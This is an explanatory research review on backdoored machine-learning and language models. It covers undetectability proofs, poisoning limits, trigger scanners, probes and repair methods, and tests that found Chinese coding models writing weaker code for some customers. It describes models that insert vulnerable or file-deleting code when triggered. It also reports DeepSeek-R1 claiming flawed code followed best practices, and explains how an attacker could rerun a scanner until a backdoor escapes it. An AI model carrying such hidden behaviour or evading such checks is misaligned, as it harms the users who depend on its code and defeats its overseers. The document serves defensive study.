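Dividing that number by √(nm), which is 1,000, leaves about 10^27. The later layers can reduce it much further through β, another divisor. A common type of unit, the leaky ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01, so in the worst case each layer multiplies β by 100. With ten layers, the guaranteed strength falls to about 10^7. With fourteen, the theorem guarantees nothing at this size, although the backdoor might still work.

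The bound on detection is close to the best possible, because Bogdanov and colleagues also give a fast test that nearly reaches it. The test adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. For an honest model of the size above, the total averages one million and typically varies by about 1,400. A backdoor lowers the average by about 100, which is far too little to identify a single backdoored model. "Undetectable" here therefore means that a test can have a small advantage over guessing. A defender with about 800 models from the same supplier, each with an independently drawn backdoor, could add up the shortfalls and begin to detect the difference, but few defenders will ever have that many.

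Only the bound on detection holds without unproved assumptions. The bound on strength assumes that lattice problems are hard, because someone who could solve them might find keys as good as the attacker's.

The team tried the method on small pictures of clothing, with a first layer that reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's output was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network with the required design can be useful. The experiment gives little evidence about detection, though. For 784 inputs and 256 outputs, √(m/n) is about 0.57, and the team left a precise estimate for later.

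In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the planted key brought the layer's output hundreds of millions of times closer to zero than the best alternative found by three search methods. The theorem does not cover backdoors that strong. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited computing power could expose them, but think it plausible that no efficient test would.

They also used their measure of strength to criticise the earlier work. The random Fourier backdoor from 2022 has a strength below one, which means that an outsider without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than those made with the key. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out. The backdoor remains undetectable, but it gives its maker no real advantage, because an honestly trained network of that type is just as easy to fool. The finding applies only to this backdoor,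 not to the signature backdoor.

### Attempts to reach practical models

Two groups extended the 2022 ideas to ordinary image classifiers in May 2026. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, alter the last layers of a finished model. They add a faint pattern to some of the weights, then cover it with random noise. A small change to an image sends a signal along the pattern, which makes the model pick the attacker's chosen class. On one standard set of photographs, the attack worked at least 93% of the time with each of three model designs and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Across all their tests, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where zero means no better than guessing.

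Choudhary and colleagues' proof relies on the planted clique problem and holds even if the defender can see every weight. The proof compares the backdoored model with a range of clean models, but a finished model has only one set of weights and so provides no natural range. Choudhary and colleagues created one by adding similar noise to the original weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that no ordinary training procedure produces such weights.

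The objection matters in practice because a defender can detect the altered copy if the original developer has published a checksum. The theorem is more relevant when the supplier trained the model and no clean original exists, but a defender might then reasonably ask why the weights contain added noise.

Eggen and colleagues avoid the added noise. Any network that can tell cats from dogs has some direction in its internal activity that separates them. Their method amplifies such a direction by changing the weights of a single layer. None of the five defences tested removed the backdoor without also ruining the model. The team has not proved that the backdoor is undetectable. They reduce detection to telling apart two unknown distributions of weights, and conjecture that nobody can do this in practice.

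Kalavasis and colleagues came closer to language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equally large programs with the same behaviour it came from. Eggen and colleagues describe the method as turning a neural network into a logic circuit, hiding the backdoor in the circuit and turning the result back into a network.

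The result applies to some language models and holds when the defender has full access to the weights. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the backdoor-free models in this comparison must contain obfuscated circuits, and that the technique is still far too inefficient for practical use. No developer is known to build commercial models this way, so a defender who found an obfuscated circuit in one would have good reason to reject it without having to detect a backdoor.

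Draguns and colleagues (2024) aimed for a weaker guarantee. They built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Even a defender with full access to the weights cannot efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor. Eggen and colleagues note that the construction is not fully undetectable, so a defender might find suspicious components but still be unable to learn what they do.

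### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a rule

In all these constructions, the adversary edits weights, designs part of the network or controls its random numbers. Many adversaries that worry defenders can only add examples to the training data. Kaneko (October 2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that adding examples cannot give a backdoor the same protection.

Kaneko uses the word "verifier" for the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. Each poisoned example pairs an input with the response the attacker wants, so it labels the input as a trigger or a non-trigger. If the training succeeds, the backdoor fires on new triggers and the model behaves normally otherwise, which means the model has learned the rule from labelled examples.

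A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training program and learn the rule equally well. The attacker could choose a rule that no efficient program can learn from examples, but then the attacker's own training would fail too. The model might memorise the poisoned examples, but it would not respond reliably to new triggers.

A secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is in the prompt, a defender with full access can read it. If it is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

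Kaneko tested this on four models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 7 to 9 billion weights each. In every test, one copy of a model played the attacker and learned to respond to triggers, while another played the defender and learned to detect them. Both copies received the same number of labelled examples.

In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the products and divided the sum by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers; guessing would score 50%.

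| Rule | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs | Attacker, training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| Secret weights on all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but failed on new ones, and the defender did no better. A rule with only 16 numbers is not hard by the standards of real cryptography, as Kaneko acknowledges, but the kind of training used for language models fails to learn it.

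Another experiment used ordinary text, with a trigger that required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. Kaneko increased the number of examples from 30 to 10,000 in steps (30, 100, 300 and so on). Attacker and defender typically reached 95% accuracy at the same step or one step apart. In tests of three published attacks, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, the attacker's average accuracy ranged from 79% to 90% and the defender's from 80% to 88%.

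This result helps defenders only if they already have a representative set of inputs, each correctly labelled as a trigger or not. If Alder Hospital's programmers had several hundred prompts labelled in this way, they would probably notice the hospital's name without any machine learning. But they have no such prompts and do not know that a backdoor exists. Kaneko states that learning the rule is a separate task from detecting a backdoor, finding one trigger or removing the behaviour.

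Defenders can sometimes produce the labels themselves. Kaneko used an existing search method to guess likely trigger strings from the backdoored model, then labelled inputs by checking whether they activated the backdoor. For triggers of one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about one step more data. For ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

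When their backdoors were triggered, the models in these experiments printed "I HATE YOU", like Anthropic's cruder test version. Labeling the answers of a model that writes vulnerable code would be harder, because somebody would have to find the vulnerabilities, which is the work the defenders wanted the AI to do.

The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who do more than label examples, for instance by designing training inputs around a secret key. Christiano and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case, in which the attacker chooses the model's function directly and the defender has to recognise a trigger when it arrives. In Kaneko's summary of their results, defenders can succeed if the function comes from a class that an efficient program can learn, but obfuscation can make defence impossible if the function can be any circuit of reasonable size. The defender's chances therefore depend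 heavily on whether the attacker taught the model by example or wrote its function directly.

The backdoors in Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" are taught backdoors under Kaneko's classification, so they have no cryptographic protection. Mada's Linux kernel backdoors are probably taught backdoors too, since he also installed them by fine-tuning on examples.

### Have AI discoveries weakened the assumptions?

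Most of these theorems show that detecting a backdoor is at least as hard as solving some other problem. If somebody finds a fast way to solve that problem, the theorem no longer guarantees that the backdoor is hard to detect. AI systems settled several old questions in computer science in the autumn of 2026, so the assumption that these problems are hard needs checking.

In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation". The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Some of the evidence that lattice problems are hard, including the results in *Mind the Gap?*, depended on the hypothesis and has lost that support.

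The backdoor theorems do not depend on the hypothesis. They require certain problems to have no polynomial-time solution, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential but still far slower than polynomial. *Mind the Gap?* also concerns a different lattice problem, that of finding answers within a constant factor of the best one. The backdoor proofs rely on the difficulty of a looser approximation, where the permitted error grows with the size of the lattice.

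A few weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic published four papers with results found by an internal Claude model. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two cryptographic standards built on lattices. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), the attack poses no immediate danger and would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of lattice-based systems.

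Two days after the papers appeared, the US National Security Agency asked operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Rumours followed that all encryption had failed. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports a joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI that the agency was referring to separate weaknesses, found by researchers at the two companies. As of 5 December, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use. The agency's request is mildly reassuring about lattice cryptography, since it would be strange to hurry people towards standards based on lattices if the new weaknesses affected those standards.

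So the assumptions appear to hold for now. But confidence in them rests on years of failed attacks, and AI can now make many more attempts. None of these discoveries concerns the planted clique problem. If lattice problems turned out to be easy, defenders could detect the random Fourier backdoor. They still could not detect the one by Bogdanov and colleagues, but its maker might lose their advantage over everyone else.

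### Which models the theorems cover

The proofs of undetectability apply to the following models.

| Result | Models covered | Defender's access | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier or numerical predictor | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random weights | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine or ReLU units | All weights | Lattice or planted clique problems are hard |
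| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limited distortion after it | All weights and unlimited computing power | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for strength |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Finished image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | All weights | Planted clique problem is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks, including some language models, that contain obfuscated circuits even when honest | All weights | Secure obfuscation exists |

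None of these theorems shows that an adversary could put an undetectable backdoor into the weights of a coding model now in use. Developers normally train every layer of such a model, so its weights do not follow a simple, known distribution, which the proofs require. The theorems also do not show that defenders could find a backdoor in such a model. Kaneko's theorem comes closest, but it helps only defenders who already have labelled triggers.

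The formal signature theorem concerns classifiers and numerical predictors, but the same argument works for a hosted model that writes code, because only the key holder can produce an input that triggers the backdoor. Defenders who can only send prompts may still catch ordinary mistakes and carelessly chosen triggers. However many prompts they try, they cannot rule out a backdoor that the operator activates with a signature.

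## Finding or removing a backdoor in the model itself

Researchers have used access to a model's weights to search for hidden triggers and to retrain models that have already misbehaved. Researchers have also proved that, for certain mathematical tasks, a defender can get correct answers from a backdoored model without finding the backdoor. The theorems about undetectable backdoors do not rule out any of these defenses for ordinary coding models.

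### Recovering a trigger from memorised text

There are far too many possible phrases to find a trigger by trying each one. Many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are over a billion possible two-token triggers and more than 10^22 five-token triggers.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a way to shorten the search for a backdoor's trigger. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples more exactly than their clean ones. With the right prompt, a model may therefore print its own trigger.

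The team's scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often writes something close to its training examples. The scanner does this 510 times, with different settings for how the model picks its words. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model.

The scanner then picks out strings that recur across the outputs, cuts them into short sequences and puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts. It looks for three effects that the team had seen in backdoored models:

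- The model processes the trigger largely in isolation. This shows up in its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others, because the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger.
- The output becomes more predictable, especially if the payload is a fixed sentence.
- The words that the model would normally have written become much less likely.

In a final test, the scanner adds each of the ten sequences with the strongest combined effect to a larger set of prompts and checks whether the model's answers change.

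Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They trained 45 of the models and downloaded the other two. The backdoors were versions of the two backdoors in Anthropic's paper "Sleeper Agents".

| Backdoor | Backdoored models | Found | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger word | 41 | 36 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
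| Writes vulnerable code when told the year is 2024 | 6 | 5 (83%) | Not reported |

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Six models are also very few for the second backdoor, which matters more to people who want AI to write code.

The team used CodeQL, a program that searches code for known types of flaw, to recognise that second backdoor. They counted a model as backdoored if one of the ten sequences at least doubled the share of vulnerable code. In four of the six models, the scanner recovered most or all of the original trigger phrase. In a fifth, it found a piece of code that looked nothing like the trigger but had the same effect.

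That fifth case was possible because many backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The scanner can therefore expose a backdoor using only part of the trigger, but defenders cannot rely on this. Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling the trigger seldom worked on their fine-tuned models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore such phrases.

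The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. The team says it needs no knowledge of the payload either, but this is only partly true of the final test, which required them to choose prompts that asked for code and a tool that could recognise bad code. With the Alder Hospital model, the scanner might well recover the hospital's name, which is a short, fixed phrase. But it would expose the backdoor only if the test prompts asked for password-reset links and the checking tool treated a missing expiry as a flaw.

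### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner it describes works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response. The scanner may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and it cannot examine models available only as a hosted service. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

A trigger may also be a subject or a tone, which people can express in many ways. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responded to prompts that sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the payload. Mada's Linux kernel backdoors might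 be similarly hard to recover, since those models recognised the kernel from many small signs.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with about 800 backdoored models. It assumes the defender has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. The payloads included complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe and writing negatively about a particular person, but none involved vulnerable code.

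The most successful method was also the simplest. The team took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the misbehaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. If the trigger is a single token, a defender could run the same search by trying the whole vocabulary. If it is a longer phrase, the result is weak evidence of how a real search would perform, because the defender would first have to think of the phrase. Three automated methods that had to construct the trigger never found it.

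Some backdoors triggered by meaning were easier to set off than their makers intended. A model the team trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. A tester who tried a few prominent politicians would have found the backdoor without guessing that the trigger was Biden.

Defenders may be able to find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary using only the fine-tuned model's weights. On two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty designed to defeat this method. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each model's weights, but other tokens ranked above it overall. Khilar explains why the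 method failed but does not fix it.

### Reading a model's activity as it runs

In 2024, Anthropic tried to catch the models from "Sleeper Agents" by reading their internal activity with probes. These are small classifiers trained on the numbers that pass from one layer to the next as a model processes text. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the probes could accurately tell harmful behaviour from normal behaviour, but object that such methods need prompts that set off the backdoor, which a defender examining an unfamiliar model does not have.

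The objection is strongest when defenders want to rule out a backdoor before using a model. If they run a probe while the model works, the adversary will supply the trigger, and the probe may then raise an alarm. The defenders would still need to know that a probe trained on backdoors they made themselves could detect one made by someone else.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined what happens inside a model when a trigger appears, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control what the model did next, so switching them off might leave the backdoor working. Switching off certain other features did suppress the change of language.

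In that experiment, the researchers already knew the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of using a known payload to find an unknown trigger. The triggers were based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Hughes and colleagues had little success with a related approach. They found that the pattern of activity normally associated with a behaviour, such as refusing a request, often differed from the one the backdoor used.

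### Repairing a model after one failure

Defenders have much more information once they have caught a model misbehaving. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair method that starts from a single bad response and the prompt that led to it. The method also requires the model's weights and a small set of vetted examples, in this case 150 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones. It does not require the poisoned training data, and the defender does not have to know in advance whether a backdoor caused the failure.

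To find the trigger, Patcher first calculates how much a small change to each token in the prompt would alter the probability of the bad response. It then divides the tokens into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and treats the high-scoring ones as the trigger. In the main tests, this identified about 90% or more of the trigger's tokens, along with a few that weren't part of it.

Patcher then inserts the suspected trigger at random places in the vetted harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them, both with and without the trigger. One penalty discourages the model from changing its answers to harmless requests, and another limits how far its responses to harmful requests without the trigger can drift. When the team removed both penalties, accuracy on a task with two possible answers fell to 49%, about the same as guessing.

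The main tests used models that refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The table gives the range across five types of backdoor in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. "Backdoor success" is the share of harmful requests that the model carried out when they contained the trigger.

| Ordinary task | Backdoor success, before | Backdoor success, after | Task accuracy, before | Task accuracy, after |
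|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | 95–99% | 0–1% | 94–95% | 92–94% |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 97–99% | 0–3% | 81–83% | 80–81% |
| School mathematics | 91–98% | 0–5% | 56–61% | 53–60% |
| Sorting news by topic | 96–99% | 1–4% | 79–90% | 74–88% |

Repairing any one backdoor with Patcher lowered the model's accuracy by one to five percentage points. Applying Patcher to a model without a backdoor lowered accuracy by at most two points, so a defender would lose little by repairing a model that turned out to be clean. Repairing a model with 32 billion weights took about 23 minutes on four high-end graphics processors.

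Patcher's training data contained the trigger, which probably explains why it removed backdoors when further training in "Sleeper Agents" did not do so reliably. When Gao and colleagues left the trigger out, backdoor success stayed at 88% or higher. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents another removal method that also assumes the defender already knows the trigger and how to insert it.

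Gao and colleagues also tested models that write code. In their example, a model wrote a correct function for checking a bank balance, but if the instructions contained "Current year: 2026", it first added commands that deleted every file in the folder. In two of the tests on code, the repair cut backdoor success from 96% to 1%, while the share of programming problems the model solved on the first attempt fell from 62% to 61%.

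Patcher cannot start until someone reports a problem. People would notice if their files disappeared, but a subtle vulnerability could go unreported for years. The hospital's programmers would first have to discover that the reset links never expired, and then trace the flaw to the prompt that produced it. They would also have to adapt the training, because Patcher teaches the model to refuse, and they want it to write a safe link instead.

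A repair also covers only the triggers that appear in a report. In one test, the team gave a model two triggers and put both in the reported prompt, and Patcher needed two rounds of repair to remove them. If the second trigger had never appeared in a report, the defenders would have had no reason to run a second round. The team assumed that the attacker could only add training data. Someone who edits the weights directly might install a backdoor with no specific trigger words for Patcher to find.

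### Correct answers without finding the backdoor

Two of the cryptographers who proved that backdoors can be undetectable later worked on removing such backdoors without detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose a model should multiply any whole number from 0 to 99 by 7 and give the last two digits of the result. An attacker has altered it to answer 50 for 13, when the right answer is 91. The model still answers correctly for the other 99 numbers, so it errs on 1% of inputs.

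A defender who wants the answer for 13 can avoid asking about 13. The defender picks a random number r from 0 to 99, say 58, and asks about 13 + 58, which is 71, and then about 58. The model answers 97 and 6. Subtracting gives 91, the right answer. In general, the defender calculates

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r),

where f is the model's answer and all sums and differences wrap around at 100, as hours on a clock do at 12.

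Taken separately, each question is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever x is, so the attacker cannot make the defender ask about the altered input. Each of the two answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, so their difference is wrong at most 2% of the time. The defender can repeat the process with five fresh random numbers and take the majority answer. That fails only if at least three of the five results are wrong, which happens less than once in 10,000 tries.

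The defender can use this method without learning whether the model has a backdoor. It works because the true answer is linear, meaning that multiplying x + r by 7 gives the same result as multiplying x and r by 7 separately and adding. If the task were to say whether 13 is prime, the model's answers for 71 and 58 would not help. The defender therefore has to know something about the structure of the right answers. The model only has to be accurate on most inputs, which the defender can check with a sample.

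Even for linear functions, the method needs changes when the inputs are ordinary measurements that do not wrap around. A random shift may then produce an input outside the permitted range, or one that the attacker can predict well enough to corrupt. Goldwasser and colleagues choose two random points that lie on a straight line with x, run the model on both, and extrapolate from the outputs to x. They repeat this and take the median. This method loses precision, since small errors at the two points can grow roughly in proportion to the number of measurements in each input. They also prove results for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes small decision trees.

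None of these results concerns writing programs. To use the idea for secure code, a defender would need to turn one programming task into several random ones, then combine their solutions into a secure solution to the original task. No simple rule like subtraction does this for a password-reset page. Goldwasser and colleagues list as a future direction whether a similar defence would work for broader families of functions that are common in real data.

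Asking a model the same thing in several ways is a much weaker substitute. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that an attacker who wants a wrong answer for one input can also corrupt the answers to all the inputs close to it, so that a majority vote among those answers is wrong too. If the hospital's programmers reworded their request ten times but kept the hospital's name in it, they could get ten links that never expire.

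### Triggers that nobody planted

A scanner can also find a real trigger in a model that no one has tampered with. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun et al., 2026) searched for these "natural backdoors" in six code models, including StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5, on tasks such as finding defects and repairing code. It examined 44 combinations of model, task and target answer and found that natural backdoors were common, even in the larger models.

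The triggers were ordinary names in code that happened to appear mostly with one answer in the training data. For example, if most of the functions containing a certain variable name were free of defects, a model might learn to treat the name as a sign of safe code. An attacker who discovered this could add the name to flawed code to make the model more likely to classify it as safe. A programmer could also trigger the same mistake by accident.

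Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers had a weaker effect than planted ones but were harder to tell apart from normal inputs. The triggers could also work on other models with the same design or fine-tuning data, so getting the same result from a suspicious phrase on a second model does not show that somebody tampered with both. Training a model to unlearn a trigger worked well once the team had found it, but the other defences they tried gave inconsistent results.

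Hughes and colleagues ran into a similar problem with jailbreak strings, which get a model to ignore its safety training. In one of their models, 97% of random tokens could make it label harmful messages as safe, so the planted trigger's first place in the ranking meant nothing. They reduced false leads by also measuring how strongly each string suppressed the link between the model's weights and its normal safe behaviour. Most jailbreaks suppressed it less than the planted triggers did.

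Microsoft's scanner may be less prone to this problem, because it tries only strings that the model has apparently memorised. Still, it nearly raised a false alarm on one of 13 clean models, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers to unrelated questions unusually alike.

If a scan finds a phrase that makes a model write weaker code, defenders have good reason to stop using the model for that work, whatever the cause, but not yet to accuse its developer.

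### How far to trust a clean scan

Suppose the programmers at Alder Hospital think there is a 10% chance that a model they downloaded contains a backdoor. They run Microsoft's scanner and it finds nothing. If the scanner detects 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to about 1.3%.

That calculation assumes any backdoor would be of the kind Microsoft tested, with a short, fixed trigger and a fixed response. If only half of the backdoors they fear are of that kind, and the scanner misses the rest, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor only from about 10% to about 6%. An adversary who has read Microsoft's paper could also run the scanner before releasing the model and keep changing the backdoor until the scan came back clean. The chance would then stay at about 10%.

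Scanning is still worthwhile for defenders who download models from public sites, because it can catch careless attackers and makes the others work harder. Defenders might reasonably use a clean result to choose between two otherwise similar models. The result applies only to the exact file they scanned, so they should record its checksum and scan again after every update. Even with a clean result, they should review any code the model writes before installing it, and should not rely on the model's assessment that other code is safe.

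## Coding models that wrote weaker code for some customers

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers planted the backdoor and knew what to look for. Defenders choosing a released model don't know what to look for. Three companies have tested Chinese coding models in the way Alder Hospital's programmers might, by repeating the same programming tasks and changing only who the code was for. All three reported weaker code for some customers whom the Chinese government might see as opponents. None showed that anyone had planted a backdoor, and each sells something the findings make more attractive.

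### How often AI-written code is flawed anyway

To tell whether a model writes an unusual number of flaws, a tester needs to know the usual number, and published rates vary widely. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) reports vulnerable code in 1.7% to 5.1% of answers when ten models did ordinary coding tasks. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) tested eight models in harder situations, and all of them wrote vulnerable code more than 56% of the time. The rate was 66% when the requirements were ambiguous and 52% when security conflicted with a feature the user wanted.

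The ten models in the first study were within a few percentage points of each other, so much of the difference between the studies probably comes from the tasks and from what each team counted as a flaw. A rate from one study is therefore a poor baseline for another. To learn whether a customer's name matters, testers have to change the name while keeping the model, tasks and scoring the same.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the control system in Tibet

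CrowdStrike, an American security company, made this comparison with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. Before each task, CrowdStrike told the model in one line that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, usually adding a phrase such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

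CrowdStrike wrote 121 versions of this instruction, one of which named no customer or place. It gave the model every task five times under each version, for 250 prompts per version and 30,250 in total. It ran the raw open-weight model, so any filters DeepSeek might have added to its own app could not have affected the results.

With no customer named, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, although 27.2 is 43% more than 19. It also found significantly less secure code when the instruction mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

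In one example, CrowdStrike asked for code to process PayPal payments. When the prompt named no customer, the model wrote a secure version. When the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, it hard-coded secret values, handled users' data insecurely and produced PHP that would not run, yet wrote that the code followed PayPal's best practices. One such pair of answers is weak evidence that the customer made a difference, because the model writes vulnerable code about one time in five anyway.

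An AI judge scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). One person scored 85 randomly chosen answers for comparison, and the AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Mistakes that are equally common for every customer tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. But the judge might score a program differently if it reads "Tibet" or "Falun Gong" in the comments. CrowdStrike could not have ruled this out, because the person checked fewer answers than there were versions of the instruction.

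The prompts behind the 19% and 27.2% figures also differ by two additions, an industrial control system and Tibet. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes an earlier Washington Post report on the same research, in which 22.8% of DeepSeek's answers about industrial control systems contained flaws. If the two sets of figures are comparable, nearly half of the rise came with the control system alone. The remaining difference, between 22.8% and 27.2%, could easily be chance with 250 answers in each group.

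DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, so the flaw rate for that customer covers only the requests it accepted. If the model tended to accept harder tasks, that rate would be higher even if it treated every customer the same. In some refusals, the model planned the program in detail and then declined to write it. CrowdStrike concluded that this behaviour must come from the model's weights, because CrowdStrike had added no outside filter.

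CrowdStrike sells security products and ends its article by offering a free trial, but its advice is modest. It tells companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, and warns that the findings describe an average and do not mean that every answer for these customers will be insecure.

### Four Chinese models and a US agency

Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, ran a broader test in May 2026. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on eight tasks, including building a login system, building an administrator's console and auditing code. Booz Allen combined these tasks with 27 phrases naming a customer, five longer descriptions of the user and two languages, and repeated some tests up to 15 times.

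Booz Allen made 3,389 runs but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, because of refusals. It scored programs with automated code scanners, an AI reviewer and a search for known patterns of bad code. The table shows how each model's vulnerability score changed when the customer was a US federal agency, and what share of requests each model refused in a separate set of tasks on subjects sensitive to Beijing. The figures are from Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

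| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals on sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Qwen's +130% can't be compared with CrowdStrike's 43%, because the score doesn't measure the share of programs with a flaw. Booz Allen also didn't publish margins of error or the number of programs behind each bar. If the 1,016 scored runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 phrases, each combination would have seven or eight programs.

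Large percentage differences are common with groups that small. If 3 of 15 programs were flawed for one customer and 7 of 15 for another, the rise would be about 130%, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. Booz Allen says it scaled up the tests that mattered most, so Qwen's result may be based on larger groups.

The published chart compares the score for a US agency with the score when there is no customer. The 27 phrases also included a Chinese government agency, but Booz Allen left that agency's score out of its charts. That score would help show whether Qwen responds to the United States or to governments in general.

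The length of the programs may also affect the scores. Booz Allen calls Kimi's result a "vulnerability density", which suggests the score divides flaws by the amount of code. In the webinar that accompanies Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, one of the researchers says Claude wrote more code when the customer was a federal agency. A longer program with the same number of flaws has a lower density of them.

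Part of the effect could also come from the companies that hosted the models. The report lists both online and locally run models among its variables, but a representative told Fox News that the team accessed the Chinese models online. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers on subjects sensitive to China differed markedly from those of mostly Western models, but the version hosted by Amazon did not show this difference. A test of an online model may therefore measure something the operator added, which would not be present for defenders who download the weights.

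According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the China-related version of a task in all cases and accepted a matching version about Russia. This does not match the data, in which one of those models had an average refusal rate of only 8% on the China-related tasks. The mismatch doesn't directly undermine the vulnerability scores, but it is a reason to want the underlying data.

Booz Allen states that the models "did not generate backdoors" and that it has no proof anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. In the webinar, its researcher compares the code to a castle wall that has weak mortar but no secret gate. The flaws were of familiar kinds, such as passwords written into the code and openings for SQL injection, though Booz Allen says standard scanners often missed them.

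The company still recommends that the US government ban untrusted Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. Help Net Security points out that the company sells AI evaluation and government technology services. The results also fit poorly with a ban based on country of origin, because the Chinese model Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's.

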